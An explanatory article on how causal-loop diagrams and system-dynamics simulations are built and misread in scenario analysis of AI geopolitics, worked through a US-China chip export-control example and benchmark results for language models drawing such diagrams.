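# Causal-loop diagrams and influence graphs in scenario analysis of AI geopolitics: how they work, what they can show and where they fail

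## What causal graphs are and why scenario analysts use them

A causal graph is a drawing of what influences what. Words stand for quantities that can rise and fall, and an arrow from A to B means that a change in A causes a change in B. Scenario analysts use two main kinds. A causal-loop diagram marks each arrow with only a plus or a minus. An influence graph, also called a weighted dependency graph, puts a number on each arrow so that a computer can calculate the effects of changing a quantity. In both kinds, arrows can lead back to the quantity where they started, forming a feedback loop. This is their main appeal for analysts of AI geopolitics, which has many suspected feedback loops. For instance, Washington restricts chip sales because Chinese AI is advancing, and China builds its own chips because Washington restricts sales.

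### Scenarios and forecasts

The word "scenario" came to futures research from the film business. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research organisation, adopted it after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay". He reportedly liked that it emphasised making up a story more than forecasting. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) recount this history and compare more than 400 full and partial definitions from later scholarship. They find more agreement than the field's complaints of "confusion" suggest. A scenario concerns the future and the outside forces that shape it. It should be possible and plausible, take the form of a story or narrative description, and belong to a set of real alternatives. Their sample leans towards a tradition that the oil company Shell developed and that judges rigour by plausibility. Other schools write about preferred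 or probable futures.

The OTexts online textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* explains that a forecast is usually meant as a likely outcome, whereas each scenario in a set may have a low probability of occurring. In the preface to a workshop report (IPCC, 2023), the working-group chairs of the United Nations' climate panel also call scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts". They describe scenarios as based on coherent, internally consistent assumptions about driving forces and the relationships between them.

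Causal graphs help with that last requirement, that a scenario's parts fit together. A scenario is not refuted merely because something else happened, so its consistency is the main thing to criticise. For example, whether severe export controls are consistent with a weak Chinese chip industry depends on how one thinks the controls affect Chinese investment.

### Why feedback is hard to tell as a story

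Feedback means that a quantity influences itself through other quantities. This is hard to convey in a written narrative, which presents causes first and then effects. The writer can say that export controls led to investment and that investment led to better chips. It is much harder to show that, at the same time, better chips are changing the controls and another effect of the same controls is working in the opposite direction.

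Formal methods of building scenarios do not always solve this problem. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a 2025 set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, started from nine yes-or-no parameters, including automated AI research, a narrow US lead over China and an escalating US-China rivalry. These give 512 combinations. The team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It had chosen parameters that were as causally independent of one another as possible, but its reasons for including them describe many causal links. Large-scale misuse of AI could change the odds of an arms race or a treaty, and an arms race could lead developers to cut corners on safety. The team also excluded any arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments were unlikely to escalate without it. Yes-or-no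 parameters can record that rivalry and automated research are both present, but not that the rivalry speeds up the research, which in turn intensifies the rivalry. The Centre lists rapid feedback loops among the features of advanced AI that complicate long-range scenario planning.

A reasonable explanation can miss a feedback loop. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, the MIT engineer Jay Forrester recalled talking to people from General Electric, whose household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half their staff. The obvious explanation was that business cycles made demand go up and down. Forrester asked how the company decided on hiring and inventory. Using notebook columns for inventories, employees and orders, he worked out by hand how many people the company would hire each week under its own rules. Employment could swing even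 when incoming orders stayed constant, because managers' reactions to inventories changed the inventories, which led them to react again.

### Nodes, links, polarity and loops

A *node* is a quantity that can rise or fall. A *link*, or edge, is an arrow from one node, the cause, to another, the effect. A link's *polarity*, or sign, is plus if an increase in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and minus if it makes the effect lower.

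In a savings account, the balance earns interest, so the link from balance to interest is a plus. The bank adds the interest to the balance, so the link back is also a plus. At 5 per cent, $1,000 earns $50 in the first year, $52.50 in the second and about $55.13 in the third. A closed chain like this, which amplifies a change in any of its nodes, is a *reinforcing loop*. It also amplifies decreases, so somebody who withdraws $200 loses the interest on it, and then the interest on that interest.

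A thermostat is the opposite case. When the room gets warmer, the thermostat cuts the heating, so the link from temperature to heating is a minus. More heating makes the room warmer, so the link back is a plus. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops, the heating comes on and warms the room again. A closed chain that counteracts a change is called a *balancing loop*.

A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs and reinforcing if it has an even number, including zero. Martinez-Moyano (2018) explains why in *A Primer for System Dynamics Modeling and Simulation*. Each minus sign reverses the direction of the change travelling around the loop, so the change returns reversed after an odd number of minus signs and in its original direction after an even number.

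The definition of polarity includes the words "than there would otherwise have been" because a variable can fall even when a positive link is pushing it up. If the owner of the account withdraws $100 a year and earns $50 in interest, the balance falls, but the link from interest to balance is still positive because the balance would have fallen faster without the interest. A sign describes the effect of one influence when everything else stays the same, so a node with several incoming arrows may move in the opposite direction from the one that any single arrow implies. The signs also don't indicate whether an effect is good or bad. Debt grows through a reinforcing loop, and a balancing loop can defeat a good policy.

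### The export-control example

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI. Supporters expect such controls to slow Chinese AI, and critics expect them to spur China to build its own chip industry. A graph with just four nodes and five links can show both expectations. The example is illustrative, and the sign of each link is an assumption.

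| Link | Sign | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| US controls → Chinese chip investment | + | Buyers cut off from foreign chips, and a government that wants independence, put more money into domestic ones |
| Chinese chip investment → Chinese AI capability | + | More domestic chips allow more training and use of AI |
| Chinese AI capability → threat perceived in Washington | + | Officials worry more about a stronger rival |
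| Threat perceived in Washington → US controls | + | Worried officials tighten the rules |
| US controls → Chinese AI capability | − | Developers cannot buy the chips they want |

Two loops run through these links. In the *catch-up loop*, controls raise investment, investment raises capability, capability raises the perceived threat, and the threat raises controls. All four links are positive, so the loop is reinforcing, and tighter controls lead to further tightening. In the *denial loop*, controls cut capability directly, lower capability reduces the perceived threat, and a lower threat loosens the controls. One of its three links is negative, so the loop is balancing. Both loops include the links from capability to threat and from threat to controls, and they differ only in how controls affect capability.

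If Washington now tightens the rules, Chinese capability falls along one path in the diagram and rises along another. The diagram doesn't show which path is stronger, so we can't use it to work out whether capability ends up lower or higher than it would have been. Martinez-Moyano uses another pair of opposed loops to make the general point that their combined behavior depends on the strength of each, which the diagram doesn't show. He measures strength by *gain*. The gain of a link is how much the effect changes for a given change in the cause, and the gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its links.

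If, to use invented numbers, one extra point of controls raises chip investment by 0.5 points and each point of investment raises capability by 0.8 points, the path through investment adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points of capability. If denial of chips takes away 0.6 points, the net effect is −0.2 and the controls have slowed China. If denial takes away only 0.3 points, the net effect is +0.1 and the controls have backfired. The five signs are the same in both cases, but the net effect is positive only if *ab* is larger than *d*, where *a* and *b* are the gains of the two links through investment and *d* is the size of the loss from denial.

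The same comparison determines whether the policy reinforces itself. Assume that perceived threat changes point for point with Chinese capability, and that controls change point for point with perceived threat. If controls work, the original one-point tightening leads to a loosening of 0.2 points, so the policy's success weakens it. If they backfire, it leads to a further tightening of 0.1 points, which again adds to Chinese capability.

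Timing also matters, because a customs officer can stop a shipment this week, while a chip factory takes years to build. Controls might therefore lower Chinese capability for some years and raise it afterwards, a pattern that Martinez-Moyano calls "better-before-worse". He adds that a decision-maker who changes posts before the downturn will believe the policy succeeded and take that lesson to the next post. A diagram that shows only plus and minus signs is equally consistent with this pattern, steady success and steady failure.

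### Where the methods came from

Four lines of work produced most of the tools now in use. System dynamics, which Forrester began at MIT in the second half of the 1950s with a problem at General Electric, replaces the arrows with equations and simulates how quantities accumulate and drain over time. Cross-impact analysis works with events and their probabilities. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 after asking whether forecasts could be based on people's perceptions of how future events may interact, and first used it in a game for Kaiser Aluminum. In *Structure of decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced cognitive maps of political elites, which are graphs of what a decision-maker professes to believe about a problem. Bart Kosko extended these in 1986 into fuzzy cognitive maps, in which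 each link has a weight between −1 and 1, according to the IEEE's *Fuzzy cognitive maps*.

A better-known relative, the Bayesian network, attaches probabilities to a causal graph but normally forbids closed loops. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, regard this as a serious limitation for social questions, and they point out a practical nuisance besides. When several experts each draw a graph without loops, one may draw an arrow from A to B and another an arrow from B to A, and the combined graph then has a loop after all. Fuzzy cognitive maps can be added together freely, at the price of the precise probabilities that a Bayesian network delivers. (Kosko is of course arguing for his own invention here, though the trade he describes is a fair one.)

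### Discussion, simulation and forecasting

Analysts put these graphs to three uses, and they ask for very different amounts of evidence.

One use of causal graphs is to organise a discussion, for which signs and a written reason for each link are enough. Two officials who disagree about export controls may discover that they accept all five links in the table and differ only over how soon Chinese factories can turn money into usable chips, which is a more useful question to debate. Models can also help people connect things they already know. Forrester describes presenting his model of urban decay, in which low-cost housing made poor districts poorer, to a group that included a New York city official from Harlem. The official at first called the argument immoral, but he accepted it after some hours of discussion and later produced a report from his own files on empty and abandoned housing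 across the city. Forrester believed the official had held the proof all along. The episode also shows how persuasive a model can be in a discussion, which it can be even when it is wrong.

A second use is to simulate behaviour. The analyst supplies strengths and delays and calculates the pattern they produce, as Forrester did in his notebook for General Electric. The result shows what would follow if the assumptions held. Osoba and Kosko turned Graham Allison's "Thucydides trap", his account of how a rising power and an established one are drawn towards war, into a fuzzy cognitive map of the United States and China. Nearly 80 per cent of the input scenarios ended in war-like conflict. That figure is a share of the starting combinations, all counted as equally likely, and not the probability of war. Osoba and Kosko say that such maps predict patterns rather than numbers.

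Forecasting is the most demanding use of a causal graph. The strengths of its links must match those in the real world, the graph must include every influence that turns out to matter, and both conditions must hold for as long as the forecast runs. Reproducing historical behaviour gives little assurance that a model meets these conditions. Martinez-Moyano rates it as a weak test, although many clients take it for powerful proof.

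Forrester's model of the world economy, the forerunner of *The Limits to Growth*, illustrates the risk of forecasting from a plausible loop. *Magical systems thinking*, an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that world output has grown about fivefold after inflation since 1970, while the death rate from air pollution fell from 185 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 100 in 2021. It says the model ruled out this combination. Growth that depletes the resources it depends on is a plausible loop, and drawing it can start a useful argument. But to forecast with it, Forrester would have needed the right strength for every link, including those he had not drawn, over half a century.

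## Drawing the diagram: signs, boundaries and where the arrows come from

A causal-loop diagram is a hypothesis about why something behaves as it does, so the analyst needs a behaviour to explain before drawing any arrows. A usable question would be "If Washington tightens chip controls now, will Chinese AI capability be higher or lower in ten years than it would have been otherwise, and will the controls keep tightening?" This specifies two quantities and a period, so the analyst can sketch a line for each quantity over the ten years and then ask what could change that path. "How does AI competition between the United States and China work?" is too broad, because it gives no reason to leave anything out.

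### From a question to signed loops

Each node must be able to rise and fall. The naming rules in O'Reilly's *Causal Loop Diagrams* therefore allow "sales" as a node but not "increased sales". For the same reason, the export-control example has a node for US controls, meaning their severity, but none for "tighter controls" or the rule of October 2022. That rule was an event, which the diagram shows as a jump in severity. Soft quantities such as morale or the threat perceived in Washington can also be nodes, and the example includes the latter.

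In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part II*, the MIT management professor John Sterman recommends separate nodes for actual conditions and people's perceptions of them. For example, managers may not know the true quality of their products, because measuring it takes time, customers don't report every defect and subordinates filter bad news. Chinese AI capability and the threat perceived in Washington differ in the same way, because officials react to intelligence estimates and company announcements, some of which are late or wrong. A diagram that merged the two into one node couldn't show officials overestimating Chinese capability.

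The analyst then signs the links one at a time. In *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, Richardson describes how beginners say "when C drops, D tends to rise" and write a plus because D rises, although the link is a minus. His remedy is to ask every time what an *increase* in the cause does, even when the story describes a decrease. For example, "When Washington worries less, it relaxes the rules" may sound like a minus, but more worry means tighter rules, so the link from worry to the strictness of the rules is a plus.

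Once every link has a sign, the analyst multiplies the signs around each loop, counting a plus as +1 and a minus as −1. This is equivalent to the odd-or-even rule for minus signs. One wrong sign reverses the polarity of every loop that includes the link. The link from threat to controls is on both loops, so getting its sign wrong would produce a catch-up loop that dampens the rivalry and a denial loop that intensifies it. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part I*, Sterman calls counting the minus signs "the fast way" to find a loop's polarity. He prefers to trace a small change around the loop and see whether it comes back reinforced or opposed, because this makes the analyst think through each link again.

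An arrow also has to stand for a cause. In Sterman's example, ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but an arrow from ice-cream sales to murders would wrongly imply that selling less ice cream would reduce murders. Causation is harder to judge for chip investment. If Chinese investment rises after Washington imposes controls, an arrow from controls to investment is right only if the controls caused some of the rise, and Beijing might have spent the money anyway. Sterman adds that correlations reflect past behaviour and may break down under a new policy, which is usually what scenario analysts are asking about.

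### Flows, stocks and the "same direction" error

Many people explain a plus sign by saying that the two quantities move in the same direction. Some diagrams replace plus and minus with S and O, for "same" and "opposite". The Open University's *causal loop diagrams* page still tells readers to check their loops by asking whether the quantities move in the same or opposite directions. Richardson objects that this reading is false for at least one link in almost any loop worth drawing.

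His example is an epidemic with three quantities: the people who can still catch the disease (the susceptibles), the number of new infections per week (the infection rate), and the people who are sick. For simplicity, nobody recovers. More susceptibles and more sick people both raise the infection rate, and infections add to the sick and subtract from the susceptibles. The infection rate rises at first, then falls as the disease begins to run out of people to infect. While it falls, the number of sick people keeps rising, though more slowly, and the number of susceptibles keeps falling. If a plus meant "same direction" and a minus meant "opposite direction", the number of sick people would have to fall and the number of susceptibles rise. Under those definitions, two of the four labels in the diagram, those on the arrows from the infection rate, are wrong for the whole later part of the epidemic.

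The misreading comes from confusing stocks with flows. The number of sick people is a stock, an accumulated amount, and the infection rate is the flow that fills it. A lower infection rate still adds to it, only more slowly. Every feedback loop in a complete model contains at least one stock, so the misreading can occur in every loop.

The definition of polarity given earlier avoids the error by comparing the effect with what it would otherwise have been. When the infection rate falls, fewer people are sick the following week than would have been at the old rate, so the plus is correct. Richardson accepts this wording but thinks it hides the real issue, that one quantity flows into another. He would rather let a plus mean either "adds to" or "pushes in the same direction", depending on the link, and draw boxes around the obvious stocks.

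In the export-control example, chip investment raises capability through a stock, the chips installed in Chinese data centres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 units installed and that investment adds 30 units in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. Investment falls each year, but the installed total rises from 100 to 130, 150 and 160. If investment had stayed at its first-year level, the total would have reached 190. The link is a plus because the fall in investment left China with 30 fewer units than it would otherwise have had. An analyst who reads a plus as "same direction" might conclude from falling investment that Chinese computing power is shrinking, when it has grown by 60 per cent.

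People find the correct definition hard to apply. Schaffernicht, in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, describes teaching it to business students in Chile. He showed them graphs in which a cause jumps up and its effect, which was already falling, starts to fall less steeply. Most saw a negative link, but the link is positive because the effect ends up higher than it would have been without the jump. He found twelve possible configurations where beginners expect four, counting only sudden jumps in the cause and effects that were already rising, falling or flat. He concludes that only experienced modellers should use causal-loop diagrams and that teachers should ban them in favour of small models that students can run. That seems too strict for a policy workshop, where a diagram with its stocks marked can still help people organise an argument. But the misreading matters for AI geopolitics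 because installed chips, trained engineers and distrust between governments all accumulate.

### Hidden paths and missing loops

Sometimes a link seems to need both signs. Sterman's example in The Systems Thinker is the effect of a product's price on a company's revenue. A higher price may raise revenue or lower it, depending on how many customers leave. The solution is to draw one path through the money earned per unit, which rises with price, and another through the number of units sold, which falls. Each link then has one sign, and any disagreement is about which path is stronger.

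A single arrow from US controls to Chinese AI capability would have the same defect, which is why the export-control example has one path through denied chips and another through investment. The remaining links may still combine opposing effects. Chinese chip investment raises capability by supplying more chips, but if Beijing protects that investment by pressing AI developers to use domestic chips before the chips are any good, the pressure slows the developers down. An analyst who takes that possibility seriously needs to add a node for the share of domestic chips in Chinese data centres, with a plus arrow from investment and, for now, a minus arrow to capability.

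This splitting could go on indefinitely, but in The Systems Thinker Sterman limits it to what readers can hold in short-term memory, which he puts at five to nine chunks of information. He builds a large diagram from small ones, each showing one part of the story, and then merges the details into a simpler overview. Merging several paths into one arrow is safe only if they all have the same sign; otherwise the arrow's sign becomes ambiguous again.

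The boundary of a diagram separates the nodes it includes from everything else. A quantity outside the boundary cannot respond to what happens inside, and this can change the conclusions drawn from the diagram. Without the susceptibles, Richardson's epidemic has just one loop, in which more sick people cause more infections and more infections make more people sick. If each sick person infects one other person a week, a single case in a town of 1,000 people becomes 1,024 cases after ten weeks. Both remaining links are correct, so this impossible result comes entirely from the missing balancing loop.

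Diagrams of escalation can contain the same mistake. In the export-control example, with the weaker of the two denial effects used earlier, each extra point of controls adds another 0.4 points through the catch-up loop and removes 0.3 points through the denial loop. The four-node diagram leaves out a loop in which controls reduce American chip companies' sales, the companies lobby against the controls, and Washington loosens them. In this example, that loop removes another 0.2 points. All the numbers are invented.

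| Loops inside the boundary | Further change in controls for each point of tightening | Where a one-point tightening ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up only | +0.4 | 1.67 points |
| Catch-up and denial | +0.1 | 1.11 points |
| Catch-up, denial and lobbying | −0.1 | 0.91 points |

The last column adds up the successive rounds, for instance 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … for the catch-up loop alone. A tightening grows by two-thirds through its own effects with the narrowest boundary, but partly undoes itself with the widest. A reinforcing loop runs away only if each round is at least as large as the last, which a plus sign doesn't show. In the catch-up loop each round is smaller, so the process settles by itself. An analyst who drew only that loop, and had only signs to go by, would see controls causing more controls and nothing to stop them.

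One way to look for missing balancing loops is to ask what each reinforcing loop uses up and whom it hurts. An epidemic slows as it uses up susceptible people, and export controls hurt companies that can lobby against them.

The goal that a balancing loop works towards, like the temperature set on a thermostat, is also easy to leave out. Sterman recommends drawing it as a node so that people ask who sets it and whether it changes. In the denial loop, the goal is the level of threat that Washington will tolerate. If officials lower that level whenever Chinese capability drops, success will not loosen the controls, but readers of a diagram that omits the goal would expect it to.

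### Arrows from documents and from groups

The arrows in the export-control example are assumptions. Robert Axelrod and his associates, whose cognitive maps of political elites came up earlier, took theirs from what decision-makers had said. Coders broke a text into statements with a cause, a verb and an effect, marked each one positive, negative or neutral, and joined them into a graph that led from policy options to the things the speaker valued. To judge whether a politician had acted consistently, they added up the effects along all the paths from each option and looked for the option with a positive total. (The rule can't choose if several options have one.)

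Analysts have applied the method to the British Eastern Committee's deliberations in 1918 and to the Syrian intervention in Jordan in 1970. Before the Jordanian crisis, experts mapped a hypothetical one, and their map closely resembled the map of the real crisis.

Axelrod's maps contained hardly any cycles. The speakers argued from a policy to its consequences, and rarely followed a consequence back to the conditions that had prompted the policy. They may have thought this way, or they may only have talked this way to win over a committee. Maps of how South Korean and Malaysian policymakers saw the economic crisis of 1997 did contain feedback loops. Still, an analyst who codes official speeches on export controls should expect many arrows from controls to Chinese capability and few in the other direction. Unless the analyst finds the missing arrows in other sources, the diagram will have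 no loops, and the type of document will be the reason. Such a map is evidence of what someone professed to believe, and that belief may be false.

In group model building, the arrows come from a meeting of people who know different parts of the problem. A facilitator typically starts by asking them to sketch how the main quantities have changed over time and to write down possible causes. The group then proposes links one by one, debates their signs and looks for chains that close into loops, while the facilitator draws the diagram in front of everyone. Sterman suggests numbering the loops and letting the clients name them. A group might call a loop in which overtime reduces productivity "Burnout", and can then refer to it without listing its links.

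In a meeting, though, a junior analyst may not want to contradict an ambassador about what drives Beijing. *How to Combine Models?* (Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes interviewing people one at a time instead, so that they do not worry about their peers judging them. A facilitator can build a fuzzy cognitive map with one participant within an hour, but somebody then has to merge the maps.

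The evidence that modelling sessions improve anyone's thinking was weak for a long time. *The Cognitive Psychology*, a 1997 paper, quotes Cavaleri and Sterman's verdict that the question "remains the province of anecdote rather than rigorous follow up research". The paper asks whether participants come away with more consistent and dynamic mental models, and whether they can apply what they learned to a different problem. Participants' satisfaction doesn't answer either question. Forrester's story about the official from Harlem, who came to accept a model of urban decay after hours of discussion, is one such anecdote. Product on Purpose's *Causal Loop Diagrams*, an online guide that is sceptical of its own method, rates the evidence for the diagrams as moderate and cites a 2025 quasi-experiment in which the benefit depended on the conditions. The guide's account of that study is secondhand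 and includes no effect size, and it gives little reason to trust a diagram more because a group produced it.

### Merging several people's maps

There are three simple rules for deciding which arrows to keep when merging participants' diagrams. The *union* keeps every arrow that anyone drew, *majority rule* keeps those that more than half of the participants drew, and the *intersection* keeps only those that everybody drew. The choice can determine whether the merged diagram contains a loop, as in this hypothetical example of three analysts of export controls.

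| Link | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Survives under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls → investment (+) | yes | no | yes | union, majority |
| Investment → capability (+) | yes | no | no | union |
| Capability → threat (+) | yes | yes | yes | all three rules |
| Threat → controls (+) | yes | yes | yes | all three rules |
| Controls → capability (−) | no | yes | yes | union, majority |

The union contains both the catch-up loop and the denial loop. Under majority rule the catch-up loop breaks, because only Analyst 1 believes the investment will produce anything useful, and the merged map shows a policy that corrects itself. The intersection has no loops. A reader who saw only one of the merged maps could not tell that the analysts disagree about three of the five links, or that a different rule would produce different loops.

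In practice most modellers use the union. Schuerkamp and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which averages an arrow's weight over only the participants who drew it. One person's arrow therefore enters the merged map at full strength, however many others left it out. They give the example of an expert who wrongly believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that it outweighs the benefit. The union preserves this belief, and the simulation then gives wrong results. Schuerkamp and colleagues found nine papers proposing ways to merge such maps, including the default. Only two of the methods addressed which nodes or arrows to include, and none was based on stated criteria for a good merger.

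Merging maps by majority rule can produce a loop that no analyst drew. Suppose that each of three analysts draws two of the three links in the denial loop, and each leaves out a different one. Every link then has two votes out of three, so the merged map contains the complete loop. This may be a real discovery, since people who each know one part of a system can easily miss the loop. It may also be an artefact, if each analyst had a good reason for the omission. Only going back to the analysts can settle which it is. Schuerkamp and colleagues distinguish between physical systems, where they treat participants' maps as noisy measurements of one truth, and social systems, where they treat the maps more like preferences. Export controls involve both, since whether investment yields usable chips is a question of fact, while how much Chinese capability Washington ought to tolerate is a matter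 of preference.

Before applying any of these rules, analysts have to decide which nodes are the same. One analyst's "Chinese AI capability" may mean the quality of the best Chinese model and another's the number of chips in Chinese data centres. Merging the two nodes would attach arrows drawn for model quality to chip numbers, and vice versa. In *Compositional System Dynamics*, Li, Patterson and colleagues (2025) develop a mathematical method for joining diagrams at shared variables, and point out that software could require matching units before it joins two nodes. They write that the field had no systematic way of relating two causal-loop diagrams when one is a more detailed version of the other.

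### Would another team draw the same diagram?

The loops would deserve more trust if separate teams drew the same ones independently. Direct comparisons appear to be rare. Product on Purpose cites a 2010 paper by Schaffernicht as documenting that causal-loop diagrams are subjective and hard to reproduce, but gives no figures.

Whether two teams would draw the same diagram probably depends on whether they start from a text or from the world itself. Axelrod's coders worked from fixed texts under written rules, and the agreement between them was satisfactory. A team that starts from the world has many more decisions to make. Schaffernicht lists what a person must do before predicting how a loop will behave: pick out the variables, detect the links, find their signs, notice the loops and work out the loops' signs. His discussion of polarity takes the variables and links as given, but two teams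 are most likely to differ on these, since no rule determines whether corporate lobbying, for example, belongs in a diagram about export controls. Agreement on the signs in a given diagram is therefore weak evidence that a second team would have chosen the same variables.

### Language models as map-makers

A language model can draw a diagram in under a minute, and researchers have begun to test how well. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on two kinds of task. In 24 *translation* tests, the model had to turn sentences of the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are" into signed links. The nouns were gibberish so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge, and the hardest tests described five overlapping loops. In 18 *conformance* tests, the model had to explain the American Revolutionary War or road rage through feedback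 while following an instruction such as "at least 8 feedback loops" or "no more than 5 variables".

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1 passed every translation test. The older GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, found all the links but failed 14 tests because it gave the wrong sign to positive links phrased as decreases, such as "the less X, the fewer Y". Schoenberg and colleagues note that human beginners stumble over the same wording, and Richardson's advice to think only in terms of increases would prevent this mistake. Weaker models also left out links and invented others. In the conformance tests, 40 of the 66 failures were due to too few feedback loops. The researchers had already strengthened their software's instructions about feedback while building it, because the models, like the politicians Axelrod studied, tended to produce long causal chains that never closed into loops.

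*BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports results from an enlarged set of 53 diagram-drawing tests. Three of the added tests cover *causal reasoning* about real systems. The model is given a short background text on a subject such as a pandemic, and its diagram must include every variable and link that experts consider essential, with the right signs. Extra material is not penalized. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) reports results from the same tests for a wider range of models, including open ones run on a desktop computer.

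| Model | Tested by | Translation (of 24) | Conformance (of 18) | Causal reasoning (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Schoenberg and colleagues | 10 | 14 | – |
| o1 | Schoenberg and colleagues | 24 | 13 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Schoenberg and colleagues | 24 | 15 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Metcalf and Schoenberg | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Metcalf and Schoenberg | 24 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Metcalf and Schoenberg | 23 | 13 | 1 |
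| Kimi K2.5 | Leitch | 23 | 16 | 2 |

Translation is close to solved for sentences this simple, but causal reasoning is not. There were only three tests of causal reasoning, and the low scores may partly reflect strict scoring, since one missing link fails a test. Developers have also released stronger models since. Among the models tested, newer and more expensive ones did not reliably beat older ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall score in both sets of results, at 89 per cent.

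By 2026 some of the errors ran in the other direction. Leitch found that when instructions capped the size of the diagram, cloud-based models added surplus links 33 per cent of the time and locally run models 49 per cent. Some models also had trouble extending an existing diagram without damaging it. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all eight tests, Claude Opus 4.6 in five, and Kimi K2.5, the best of the local models overall, in one. An analyst who adds to a diagram over several weeks with a model's help would do well to compare each version with the last.

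The language models were better at criticism. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the planted errors in seven numerical models when asked to explain them, but it passed only three of the seven tests that required it to repair such errors.

The conformance and causal-reasoning tests also bear on whether independent teams would agree on a diagram. The researchers could write down one correct diagram for a gibberish world, but a real system has many valid representations. For real systems, they therefore scored only whether the model had followed the instructions or included the experts' essential links. Neither score measures whether a diagram of an arms race omits the loop that would slow the race.

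Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to supply the variables, the suspected feedback loops and the boundary themselves, so that the language model only has to organise them. A model given the five links of the export-control example in plain sentences would very probably return the right five arrows. If the diagram should also have included the lobbying loop, the model would still return only those five, unless the person writing the description had thought to include it.

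## Turning a diagram into a simulation: stocks, flows and delays

A plus on the arrow from chip investment to Chinese AI capability means that more investment produces more capability. A simulation also requires numbers for how much more and how soon. Binder, Vox and colleagues point out in *Developing System Dynamics Models from Causal Loop Diagrams* that a causal-loop diagram does not contain enough information to describe a unique model. Someone who knows the real system has to supply the rest, and software cannot make those choices automatically.

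### Stocks, flows and the update rule

The analyst first decides which nodes are stocks. Binder and colleagues suggest asking whether one could still measure the quantity if time stopped. One could still count the chips in Chinese data centres and assess the severity of US controls, since the rules would still be in force, so both are stocks. Chip investment is a flow, because spending per year can only be measured over time. Units provide a second check, since a stock measured in chips must have flows measured in chips per year. "Chinese AI capability" is too vague to classify, so the calculation below uses installed chips, which are one part of it.

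Only flows can change a stock. US controls reduce China's chip imports but don't remove chips already installed, so the arrow from the controls to Chinese capability must point to imports, the flow that adds to the stock of installed chips. Converting a diagram into a simulation often exposes gaps like this. Binder and colleagues use a diagram of a child's pocket money with an arrow from the parents' bank account to the child's cash. To make it run, they had to add an allowance that moves money from one stock to the other. They then noticed that nothing in the diagram determined the size of the allowance, and had to add something that did.

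The computer moves each stock forward in small steps of time:

stock(t + dt) = stock(t) + dt × (inflow − outflow)

Here *dt* is the time step. If a country has 100 units of chips, installs 30 a year and scraps 10 a year, then half a year later it has 100 + 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 110. The computer recalculates the flows from the new stocks and repeats the step until the end date. This recalculation produces feedback, because the flows depend on stocks that earlier flows have changed. The analyst has to provide an equation for every flow, a starting value for every stock, the length of every delay, and the run's start and end dates. Martinez-Moyano calls consistent units the most basic test of such a model. An equation that adds chips to chips per year fails this test and shows that the modeller has misunderstood the mechanism.

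Every flow also has to come from somewhere and go somewhere. William Nordhaus's DICE, an influential model of the climate and the economy from the early 1990s, broke this rule. Its equation for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has nearly the form shown above. It carries over 119/120 of the previous excess and adds 64 per cent of new emissions. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, objects that the other 36 per cent vanishes from the model, as does all the carbon that later leaves the atmosphere. In reality, the land and oceans that absorb this carbon fill up and return some of it. Correcting this increases the warming the model predicts from a given amount of emissions. Nordhaus's later model, RICE, does conserve carbon. Sterman belongs to a rival school of modelling, but anyone can check this complaint by adding up the carbon.

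### When do the controls work?

The following numbers are invented. At the start of year 0, US controls cut China's annual chip supply by 40 units, all at once. China responds with a domestic programme it would not otherwise have had. The programme delivers nothing for three years, and after that its annual output grows by 10 units each year. The stock to follow is the *accumulated shortfall*, which is the number of chips China would have installed without the controls minus the number it has installed.

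| Time (years) | Supply lost to controls (units a year) | Extra domestic supply (units a year) | Annual gap (units a year) | Accumulated shortfall (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| 7 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | −30 | 155 |
| 13.3 | 40 | 103 | −63 | 0 |
| 15 | 40 | 120 | −80 | −120 |

The shortfall reaches 120 units in the first three years. Over the next four, the annual gap shrinks steadily from 40 to zero, averaging 20 and adding another 80. The shortfall therefore peaks at 200 units in year 7. From then on, China receives more chips each year than it would have without the controls, and the surplus adds up to 5 × (*t* − 7)² by year *t*. It cancels the 200-unit shortfall when *t* is 7 + √40, or about 13.3 years.

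In year 5 the controls are working by either measure, and in year 15 they have backfired by both. Between year 7 and year 13.3, the verdict depends on the measure. China's annual supply of chips is already higher than it would have been without the controls, so an analyst who follows production will report that they have failed. Its total stock of chips is still smaller, so an analyst who counts installed computing power will report success. Spiller (2019) argues that there is no neutral way to present data over time, because they have to appear as a stock, a flow or something else.

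The figure of 13.3 years depends partly on the simulation's time step. With a one-year step, the computer applies the gap at the start of each year to all twelve months. The shortfall then peaks at 220 units and lasts until just after year 14. With a three-month step, the peak is 205. Martinez-Moyano advises shortening the step until the error is negligible, since a result should never depend on the step length.

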